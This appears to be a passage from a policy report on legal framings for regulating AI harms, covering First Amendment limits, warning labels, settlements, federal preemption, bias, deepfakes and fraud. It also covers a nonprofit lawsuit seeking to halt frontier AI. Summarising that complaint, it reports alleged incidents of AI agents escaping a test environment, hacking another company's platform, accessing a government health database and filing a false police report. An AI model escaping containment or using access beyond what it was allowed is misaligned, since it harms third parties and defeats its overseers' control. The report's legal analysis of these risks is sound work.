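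- **The *Zauderer* test**, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, applies to disclosures. A government can make a company state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own service if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.

When companies challenge a rule on free-speech grounds, they argue that it regulates content, while the state argues that it regulates function. A ban on sending users messages after midnight concerns function, while a ban on discussing suicide concerns content. A ban on pleading with users who try to leave is harder to classify, because the attempt to leave triggers it but a regulator must read the words to tell a plea from a polite goodbye. A state could also argue that the plea is misleading commercial speech, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

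| Remedy | Likely test | Recent ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that a bot is a bot | *Zauderer* | None found on companion chatbots |
| Health warning labels | Disputed | Judge blocked Colorado's label, November 2025 |
| Age limits and parental consent | Disputed | Ohio won on appeal and Nebraska lost, June 2026 |
| Limits on addictive features | Intermediate, if the rule ignores content | California kept most of its feed limits, September 2025 |
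| Duties of loyalty | Depends on whether courts must judge replies | None found on companion chatbots |
| Damages | Depends on whether the claim targets design or ideas | Judge let Garcia proceed, May 2025 |
| Settlement terms | Usually none, because the company consents | Judge entered Meta's settlement, August 2026 |

A notice that the user is talking to an AI should be the easiest measure to defend, because it states an undisputed fact about the company's own product, but its size or frequency can still make it vulnerable. In 2019 an appeals court blocked San Francisco's health warning on sugary drink advertisements because the warning had to fill 20% of each advertisement. California's three-hour reminder is much less intrusive. The state also requires companies to report the number of crisis referrals, which is easier to defend than requiring them to explain their views. In 2024 the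 same appeals court blocked a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

**Age limits.** In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites under intermediate scrutiny, and states now cite that ruling to defend age limits on social media. In June 2026 an appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors. Masnick and Gellis, who write critically about internet regulation, object that the judges ignored evidence that social media's effects on children are mixed. That same month, a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules but kept a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The Texas case concerned sexual material that states may lawfully keep from children. Most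 conversations with companion chatbots don't involve such material, so a ban like the GUARD Act would need more than the Texas precedent to survive a First Amendment challenge.

**Addictive features.** California bars platforms from giving minors certain algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. An appeals court left most of that law in force but blocked a rule that hid like counts by default, because the rule singled out one kind of content. Virginia limited under-16s to an hour a day on each platform unless a parent changed the setting. A federal judge blocked that law on 27 February 2026 (DLA Piper, *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked*, 2026).

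These rulings draw on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to show are protected expression. The court left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, which are the feeds a state would most like to restrict. It also made it harder for companies to defeat an entire law before anyone has applied it. Masnick and Gellis report that in the Florida half of that dispute, a judge who had found the state's moderation law unconstitutional five years earlier refused in June 2026 to decide the case without a trial.

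A duty of loyalty would make a company put its users' interests ahead of its own, as a trustee must. Courts could enforce it against data sales or default settings without reading any chats. If a judge had to decide whether each reply served the user, the duty would regulate content, and a company could also argue that it is too vague to follow. Damages raise the same problem, which is why it mattered so much in Garcia that Character.AI's output was treated as a design question.

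### Why disputed science weakens a warning label

In 2009 Congress ordered picture warnings for cigarettes. The FDA's first set included a man smoking through a hole in his throat. In 2012 an appeals court in Washington rejected the pictures by two votes to one. It said they aimed to provoke emotion and did more than state facts, and it found little evidence that they would reduce smoking, since the FDA itself had estimated only a small effect. Another appeals court upheld the general requirement for pictures the same year, reasoning that a picture can convey a fact.

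In March 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld the FDA's new warning images of smoking-related diseases, holding that an image could be factual and uncontroversial even if it upset people. The tobacco companies then argued that the FDA had exceeded its powers by requiring eleven warnings when Congress had specified nine. In January 2025 a Texas judge agreed that it probably had, and postponed the warnings.

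In the same month that it upheld the cigarette images, the New Orleans court rejected health warnings that Texas wanted on pornography sites. The warnings described pornography as addictive and harmful to the developing brain. The judges considered these claims too contentious for the lenient test, whereas the link between smoking and cancer was not in dispute.

If the science behind a warning label is disputed, the label doesn't qualify for the lenient *Zauderer* test, and the state must use the same disputed science to show that the label addresses a real harm. Citing a respected source may not help. In 2023 an appeals court blocked California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, which a World Health Organization agency had called probably carcinogenic but the EPA had not. The court also rejected California's alternative wording, which reported both views.

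Social media warning labels face the same difficulty. Colorado's law would have required platforms to show minors notices about the health effects of social media after an hour's use in a day, and every half hour after that. It passed the legislature with support from both parties (Beecher Local, *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit*, 2025). A federal judge applied strict scrutiny and found that the state would probably lose (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). An appeal is pending.

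Minnesota's label covers adults too, and users must acknowledge it when they sign in. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued the state's attorney general and health commissioner in April 2026, according to MPR News (2026). In its complaint, NetChoice (2026) objects that websites would have to deliver the state's message or speak up to disclaim it. The association also calls the effects of social media the subject of "intense scholarly and social debate" (quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*, 2026). The 2023 National Academies report is useful evidence for that claim.

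In *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), Minnesota's lawyers argue that the platforms, like tobacco companies, claimed their products were safe while knowing otherwise and used the First Amendment to fight warnings. The comparison is more persuasive in a deception case than in a labelling case, because a company's private worries can show that its safety claims were dishonest, but a label must state something true and not seriously disputed. NetChoice has also sued over New York's label, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

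California's social media label, due in January 2027, attributes its claims to the Surgeon General and mentions possible benefits. That wording is more cautious, but the glyphosate ruling suggests the label may still fail in court.

A label for the hypothetical companion app would have to make modest claims. "This app causes suicide" would fail because nobody has shown that it does. A statement that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week would be accurate but could mislead, since some of those users would show the signs without the app. "No regulator has checked whether this AI is safe for children" would be easier to defend but would give parents less information about the danger.

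### Settlements go further than statutes

Virginia could not enforce a one-hour daily limit, and California could not make platforms hide like counts by default. But Meta agreed in August to a two-hour limit and hidden like counts for teenagers. Like the tobacco companies in 1998, Meta gave up its free-speech objection to end the case. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that such an agreement can go beyond what a court could have ordered after a trial, because the parties' consent creates the obligation.

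Critics can object that making rules through a settlement bypasses public debate. Parents, teenagers and free-speech groups can testify against a bill, but they saw Meta's terms only after the deal was done. Teenagers who lose access at midnight never consented, though they have little legal claim to a private company's service. Defenders can reply that most attorneys general are elected, that a judge reviewed the terms, and that legislatures can still pass their own rules.

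Officials also cannot use legal threats simply to suppress speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to drop the group because of its views. A state that brought a weak consumer protection case to control a chatbot's opinions could face the same claim, though a well-founded case is different.

### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

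In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws that he considered excessive. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits, money and new federal rules. The text in the Federal Register (2025) told:

- the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws
- the Commerce Department to list onerous laws and deny some broadband funding to the states that passed them
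- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models
- the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that change an AI's "truthful outputs"

The order also requested a bill that would spare state child safety laws. As the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* points out, that exemption applies only to the proposed bill, so the task force can still challenge such laws.

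The Justice Department joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Colorado had repealed the original version by July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case concerned companion chatbots, but the second shows that the department will oppose a law that protects people from a personal injury.

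The FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy in July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory that a company that steers a model towards goals its users neither requested nor expect may be deceiving them. Ordinary errors don't count as deception, and a clear, prominent disclosure can cure the problem. Complying with a state law is no defence, and a state law that requires such deception may be invalid. EPIC (2026) objects that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws and that obeying a consumer protection law isn't deceptive.

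The theory fits most chatbot safety laws poorly, because a bot misleads nobody when it discloses that it is a bot or gives a suicidal user a crisis number. It could even help the case against companion apps, because a chatbot that steers lonely users towards longer conversations serves a goal they did not request.

Congress could displace state laws much more effectively. Republican leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommended a national standard that would affect the four framings differently.

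| Framing | State powers the proposal would keep | State powers it would remove or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | General laws against fraud and harm to consumers | AI laws that impose "undue burdens" |
| Public health | General laws protecting children | Rules on AI development, which could include approval before release |
| Product liability | General laws, probably including ordinary injury claims | Penalties for developers over a third party's unlawful acts |
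| Education | Rules for public schools' own use of AI | None named |

The wording leaves it unclear whether California's companion chatbot law, which applies only to AI, would survive. The White House also wanted Congress to require features that reduce the risk of self-harm among minors but to avoid "open-ended liability", and avoiding it could weaken families' lawsuits.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft had no provisions on children, whom Obernolte wanted to protect in a separate bill, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with audits and incident reports for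 the most advanced models. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, its sponsors say they narrowed the preemption clause, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the clause. The bill went to committee in July.

Senate negotiators then drafted a broader bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Like the AI LEAD Act, these proposals will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed them. The 1965 cigarette label shows how accepting federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws could end up protecting the companies.

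States have kept legislating on AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The White House proposes to exempt general consumer laws from preemption. The eight October suits against OpenAI, which Zweifel-Keegan describes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, rely on those laws. Consumer protection is therefore the framing least exposed to preemption.

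### Europe and Britain

European courts weigh free expression against public health more readily than American courts do. In 2016, the EU's highest court upheld picture warnings covering 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs, without asking whether the images were uncontroversial. A mental health label on a chatbot would still have to be proportionate to the evidence.

The harder question in the EU is often which government may act. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose general duties on platforms based in other member states. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a French or Danish rule for chatbots could fail on that ground. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also stops countries from adding stricter bans, but it does not affect national rules on the health and safety of products. A country that treats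 chatbot harm as a safety problem therefore has more room to regulate under that directive than one that treats it as unfair trading.

British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. They can declare it incompatible with human rights, but Parliament then decides what to do. They can also cancel regulations made under an act. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged regulations that decide which services bear the Online Safety Act's heaviest duties, and the High Court rejected the challenge in August 2025.

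Enforcement abroad is a bigger obstacle for Britain. The American forum 4chan sued Ofcom in a US court in August 2025, arguing that the regulator's demands violated the First Amendment. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 two months later, and the forum's lawyers said it would not pay. A companion app with no staff or assets in Britain could also refuse to pay.

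## How well do the framings fit AI harms other than chatbot injuries?

The chatbot cases usually have an identifiable victim who used the product and left a log of what happened. Other AI harms often lack both such a victim and such a log. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision, the person shown in a fake nude image never used the app that made it, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

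| Harm | Public health | Consumer protection | Product liability | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring or lending | Can measure the gap, but has no power over employers | Reaches lenders more easily than employers | A lost job is not the injury it usually covers | Can train recruiters |
| Sexual deepfakes | Can count victims | Can pursue app makers, though victims aren't customers | The app works as intended | Can deter pupils |
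| Fraud and persuasion | Can track losses | Reaches sellers who lie, but seldom anonymous criminals or political campaigns | Rarely covers loss of money alone | Can teach scepticism |
| Catastrophe | Testing before release | A court order to stop, if a judge will give one | Normally acts after the injury | Almost nothing |

### Biased decisions

Suppose an employer's software screens 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, and selects 100 of the men and 70 of the women for interviews. If it had selected women at the men's rate, 30 more would have got interviews. But 930 women were rejected, so each has about a 3% chance of being one of the 30. A woman who sued alone on those figures would fall far short of the more than 50% chance that a civil court requires. The harm shows up only when someone compares the two rates, as an epidemiologist would.

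Epidemiologists can't order an employer to do anything, but American civil rights law already uses the same comparison. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against a power company whose diploma and test requirements kept out many Black applicants and had not been shown to relate to the work. Plaintiffs can now challenge a neutral-looking practice by showing that it has a "disparate impact", meaning it shuts out one group much more than another. Federal agencies treat it as a warning sign when a group's pass rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's, and here the women's rate is 70% of the men's.

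The employer must then show that the software's criteria are related to the job. Even if the employer shows this, the women can win by pointing to another method that would work as well and produce a smaller gap, much as an injured user points to a safer design. When a court can't tell which applicants would have been hired, it can divide the lost pay among the whole group.

Applicants still need the statistics, which the employer and its software supplier hold. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs claims that Workday's screening software discriminated by age. A federal judge let other applicants over 40 join the claim in May 2025. Illinois's civil rights agency has proposed requiring employers to tell applicants when they use AI and which product it is, but in June 2026 it postponed the public hearing on those rules, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.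 Federal agencies have pulled back because President Trump told them in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority, but private plaintiffs and states can still bring such cases.

Consumer protection law can fill part of the gap in lending. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over claims that it had never tested its AI lending model for disparate impact. The state relied on its consumer protection law as well as fair lending law.

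None of these routes settles what an unbiased system would be. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. For example, if one group of borrowers defaults more often than another, an imperfect credit score can't both mean the same risk in each group and make each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. Restricting the software may also just return the decision to managers who have their own biases. Colorado's original AI law required "reasonable care" and impact assessments rather than a specific definition of fairness, but the state has since repealed it.

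### Sexual deepfakes

A "nudify" app that turns a classmate's photograph into a nude image works as its maker intended, so it has no defect in the usual sense. The classmate bought nothing and saw no advertisement. San Francisco's city attorney still used consumer protection law in August 2024, suing the operators of 16 such websites under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a business's breach of another law as an unfair practice.

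The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 works in a similar way. It makes publishing such images a crime, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The FTC can treat a platform's failure to do so as an unfair or deceptive practice.

The European Union has taken a more direct route by banning nudification apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply under the AI Act on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). An authority enforcing it doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived, that the product was defective or that rates of harm have risen. The ban needs none of the four framings, because legislators had already decided that these apps have no use worth protecting.

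That judgement is easy when an app's whole purpose is the harm but much harder for a companion chatbot or a general image generator, so the ban is a poor model for most of the disputes described so far. The ban also doesn't take down images that are already online, compensate anyone or stop a user from running a free model on a home computer. Laws against the images themselves have to address those problems, and Curl and Rozenshtein found that nearly all American states have them.

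### Fraud and persuasion

In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were deepfakes. The FTC can punish impostors it can find, but fraudsters are often anonymous and abroad. A product liability claim against the software maker would be difficult because a third person committed the fraud and strict liability rarely covers purely financial loss.

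The companies that move the money are easier to regulate. Since October 2024 British payment firms have had to refund most people tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. Banks are better placed than their customers to spot the fraud, though they didn't cause it. This fifth kind of response assigns the loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply, whether or not the criminal used AI.

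Persuasion is harder to classify because it may involve no lie and cause no loss. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on about 77,000 British adults. Training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Deception law covers business conduct, so it mostly doesn't apply to a political campaign that sends voters an inaccurate but persuasive chatbot. A health agency could measure how much opinions changed, but it has no standard for treating a changed vote as an injury.

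The First Amendment also limits how legislators can regulate political content. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts blocked California's and Hawaii's election deepfake laws because the laws could suppress parody and satire.

### The suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want to bar further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on the same Unfair Competition Law that San Francisco used against nudify websites.

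The nonprofits claim that five practices are unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developers may lose control of

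They also call this conduct a public nuisance. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform. It adds that other agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to Philadelphia police.

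Much of the remaining evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Tobacco plaintiffs needed discovery to show that companies knew of dangers they denied, but these warnings are public. They help prove that the companies knew of the danger but make it hard to argue that they hid it, which may be why the nonprofits rely on unlawful conduct instead of deception.

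To have standing to sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say AI threats forced them to divert resources from other planned work. That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023) the California Supreme Court accepted such costs, provided that the organisation was pursuing a genuine mission it already had and the spending was separate from the lawsuit. The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the four nonprofits, may find it harder to show that work on AI diverted resources from other work.

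Suing in state court also helps, because federal courts require a concrete personal injury. Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident without a lawyer, sued in federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted certain safety measures. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in September 2025 (*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025), citing cases holding that broad concerns and expertise don't give someone a personal stake. Hunt then filed an amended complaint and again asked for an order, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

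Courts can stop a nuisance before it happens, but they usually require proof that the harm is highly probable. Even Amodei's estimate of that probability is well below half. The nonprofits can answer that the risk itself is the harm, which a federal court effectively accepted in 1976 when it upheld limits on lead in petrol. But in that case Congress had given the EPA the job of judging danger, and no legislature has given a San Francisco judge that job for AI.

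Learned Hand's formula gives no firm answer either, because the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone on Earth, the expected loss is about 80 million lives at a probability of 1% and about eight lives at one in a billion. The hacking incidents are much better evidence because they have already happened, but they would most naturally support an order about containment and testing.

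According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the nonprofits want a court to forbid any system more capable than each company's best on the day they sued, along with AI systems that conduct or direct research into more capable AI. A judge would have to decide whether a model is "more capable" if it improves at coding but gets worse at something else. The order would not bind other developers, including those in China. California judges can also decline to apply the law the nonprofits are suing under when a case would require them to set complex economic policy.

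The suit would, however, let the companies slow down under a court order, which would carry much less antitrust risk than a private agreement. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they illegally restrained competition by agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

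Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, the other companies did not immediately respond, and none had filed an answer by 13 November. OpenAI's defence in the Hawaii case suggests what the companies will argue. MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reports that OpenAI said public nuisance doesn't cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product and that the complaints were policy issues. OpenAI has conceded more outside court. After Florida asked a judge in September to bar new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards.

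### Public health ideas beyond health

Some academics would apply public health methods to AI generally, including harms that are not illnesses. In *AI Governance* (2024), the lawyer Cason Schmit and co-authors start from harm reduction, the principle that a workable measure, such as a needle exchange, can be better than an ideal one that faces practical obstacles. Because AI changes faster than statutes, they favour starting with "soft law", meaning standards that are often voluntary and easy to update. Regulators could later strengthen these standards by rewarding companies that comply, as American health regulators do when they rely on a private body's accreditation of hospitals.

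The article also argues that public health research can help weigh bias against efficiency. Racial discrimination has measurable effects on health, so a regulator can count those effects among the harms of a biased system instead of treating bias only as a moral objection. I find this the more useful of the two ideas because it connects the statistics in the hiring example to health effects that people can compare with the money saved.

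Harm reduction fits less well. A needle exchange helps people who will keep taking drugs whatever the law says, but governments can usually order a company to change its product. The article concedes that soft law is weakly enforced. For example, almost every company with loot boxes broke the British games industry's principles on them. Harm reduction also involves learning from modest failures and revising the standards, which would not help against a harm that nobody survives.

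The public health framing may also fit privacy. *Privacy as a Matter of Public Health* (Lev-Aretz and Nielsen, 2024) compares data collection with tobacco, processed food and opioids, where companies knew more than their customers and blamed individual choice for the damage. The paper describes a range of positions. At one end, privacy law keeps its own aims and borrows public health tools such as safety standards, data taxes and audits of algorithms. In the middle, privacy violations count as a cause of poor mental health. At the far end, presented as a thought experiment, officials treat the violations as an epidemic.

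Borrowing public health tools to address privacy violations is the easiest use of the framing to defend, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that privacy is a health matter. Calling the violations an epidemic would require an agreed definition of a case, and many violations make nobody ill. An employer who secretly reads someone's messages wrongs them even if they never find out and their health is unaffected.

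### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. The British refund rule is one example, and faster repair of hospital software would be another. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects appear, so they focus on reforming institutions.

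Unlike the nonprofits' suit, this approach works against developers that no American court controls, and it doesn't require proof of who caused a harm. But it can shift costs from AI companies to banks, hospitals and taxpayers, the same complaint critics make about literacy lessons. It also depends on surviving the harm, so someone who thinks Amodei's 25% estimate is about right will want limits on development as well.

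### What attention to children leaves out

In November 2025, 36 attorneys general asked Congress not to block state AI laws and stressed the risks to children and seniors (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). Two weeks later, Branch's testimony to Congress for Public Citizen, *Enabling 21st Century AI* (2025), listed a wider set of harms, including automated discrimination, workplace surveillance and large-scale fraud. The usual remedies in the chatbot disputes are age checks, parental controls and break reminders, which do not help a 50-year-old rejected by a screening tool.

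The emphasis on children also affects which state laws would survive federal preemption. The December 2025 executive order proposed exempting child safety laws but not laws against algorithmic discrimination, such as Colorado's.

Concern for children can also help adults when the same rule can protect both. Teenage victims of deepfakes campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose removal duty applies to victims of any age. But a teenager's dependence on a companion app gives legislators no similar reason to examine how a bank's software scores loan applications.

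## Does the framing change policy, or only describe it?

Concern for teenagers helped produce a deepfake law that also protects adults, which suggests that how campaigners describe a harm affects what governments do about it. The strong version of this claim is that framing causes policy, so governments would have left smokers alone if nobody had called smoking a public health problem. The rival claim is that officials act when a statute gives them power, a company's internal documents leak, there is money to recover or a death shocks voters, and choose a label afterwards. The attorneys general of California and Delaware seem to have done this when they invoked OpenAI's charitable mission.

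### Theories of how a description could matter

The political scientist Deborah Stone made the classic case for framing in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, first published in 1989. Stone argued that people see a misfortune as a political problem once they believe human action caused it. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* explains Stone's four kinds of story, and each could fit a teenager's death after months with a chatbot:

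- **Accidental:** the teenager was already ill, and nobody is to blame.
- **Mechanical:** the chatbot did what its designers had trained it to do.
- **Inadvertent:** the company made the chatbot agreeable to please users and didn't foresee the effect.
- **Intentional:** the company knew the design was dangerous and released it anyway.

The causal story told about a harm affects the remedy. A jury can award punitive damages if the harm is presented as intentional, but nobody owes anything if it is presented as an accident. Stone called these disputes "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility" (quoted in Warnement's 2015 *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*). Stone also held that causal stories in politics are neither right nor wrong, which describes legislatures better than courts, where a judge can dismiss a story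 for lack of evidence.

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, explain how describing an issue differently can move a dispute to a friendlier venue. Specialists handle most policy out of public view. When a single interest dominates them, the result is a "policy monopoly", which depends on a favourable public image. American nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents drew attention to danger and environmental damage, because officials who had stayed out of the subject then felt entitled to intervene. Each newcomer attracts more attention, so a small change of image can lead to a large change of policy.

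Baumgartner and Jones's example of American crime policy illustrates how hard it is to prove that the image came first. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on criminal justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and Jones, with their co-author James True, say it is impossible to tell whether the coverage, the worry or the hearings were the main cause.

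Nathanson (1999), in *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*, asked why American campaigners had done better against smoking than against guns. She gives three conditions for success: a health threat that the public finds credible, support from many kinds of organisation, and an opponent who is vulnerable when a political opportunity arises. The CDC, the federal disease control agency, called gun violence a threat to public health in 1983, but Congress loosened federal gun law in 1986. Stricter laws followed in 1993 and 1994, after the National Rifle Association had alienated the police, who became the gun control movement's most useful allies.

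Amenta (2010) reports that some scholars credit social movements with most of the important political change, while others think they rarely have much influence. *Big Guns or Big Talk?* (2018) found that the NRA did influence state laws about carrying concealed weapons, but through public opinion and politics.

### What the experiments measure

Researchers can test part of the strong claim by showing randomly assigned groups different descriptions and comparing their answers. In 2022 Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and almost none on behaviour, and the effects shrank when people heard competing frames.

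Descriptions of AI change opinions. In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, messages about AI's environmental benefits lowered support for regulation, and messages about its environmental harms raised it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while the risk of extinction performed worst in every demographic group. This suggests that lawyers suing over harm to teenagers have an easier case to make to the public than nonprofits trying to halt frontier AI.

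A moving story does not always work better than plain facts. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,654 parents read either a factual climate report or a letter written as if from the future, sometimes as if by their own child. The letters had no significant effect on support for climate policies or on willingness to donate.

Some of the largest differences appear when researchers change the policy as well as the words. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Whether governments or companies did the regulating, or whether the rules were national or international, mattered only about a quarter as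 much. Because safety and innovation are different goals, not two descriptions of the same one, the experiment is only indirect evidence about framing.

The same problem affects the poll of 1,007 likely American voters in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Support for a ban on building a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative included safeguards. The poll also asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and a majority supported it each time, ranging from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

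Voters can also find an argument against a policy persuasive and still support the policy. In 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults. They were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties backed five proposals in Congress to regulate AI.

Most of these studies record what people say shortly after reading a message. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026), for example, surveyed 7,867 American adults about AI and policy, and those who saw a message had to keep it on screen for at least 30 seconds. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring political action. They asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about policy and also recorded whether respondents signed petitions on Change.org.

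None of these studies tracked whether a change in opinion led to legislation, and public opinion may not be the main obstacle to it. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach matches public preferences the least of any major power's, even among Americans. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll would bar states from regulating AI, yet the White House has been trying to limit state AI laws since December 2025.

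### Which came first

Timing is a better test. If framing changes policy, a new description of a problem should appear before the powers or rules that deal with it. If framing only describes policy, officials should already have the powers they use, or a new description should achieve little without those powers.

| Case | Description | Powers | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand smoke | Campaigners presented non-smokers as victims from 1971 | Arizona limited smoking in some public places in 1973, using ordinary state powers | Framing |
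| Nicotine | The FDA called it a drug in 1995 | The Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim in 2000, and Congress granted authority in 2009 | Legal authority |
| Leaded petrol | Doctors warned about it from the 1920s | Congress gave the EPA power over fuel additives in 1970 | Legal authority |
| Loot boxes | Belgium called them gambling and Britain did not | Neither country enforced its rules | Enforcement |
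| Teenagers' social media use | Lawyers began to blame design instead of posts | States sued under existing consumer laws | Both |

Second-hand smoke is the best evidence for the strong claim, that framing changes policy. Nathanson points out that the public accepted the danger to non-smokers well before scientists had established it. The Surgeon General did not devote a whole report to it until 1986. Describing smoking as a danger to others also weakened the industry's main argument, because people who breathed someone else's smoke had not chosen the risk. In 1981 the economist Kenneth Warner concluded that the non-smokers' movement probably explained both the fall in smoking and the spread of restrictions in the 1970s.

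The movement also benefited from the American system of government. When tobacco companies learned to block bills in state legislatures, campaigners went to town councils, where the industry had less influence. In Congress, which the industry knew well, the health framing achieved much less. Between 1966 and 1976 Congress excluded tobacco from five laws on product safety, labelling and dangerous substances, although the Surgeon General had already declared smoking a hazard.

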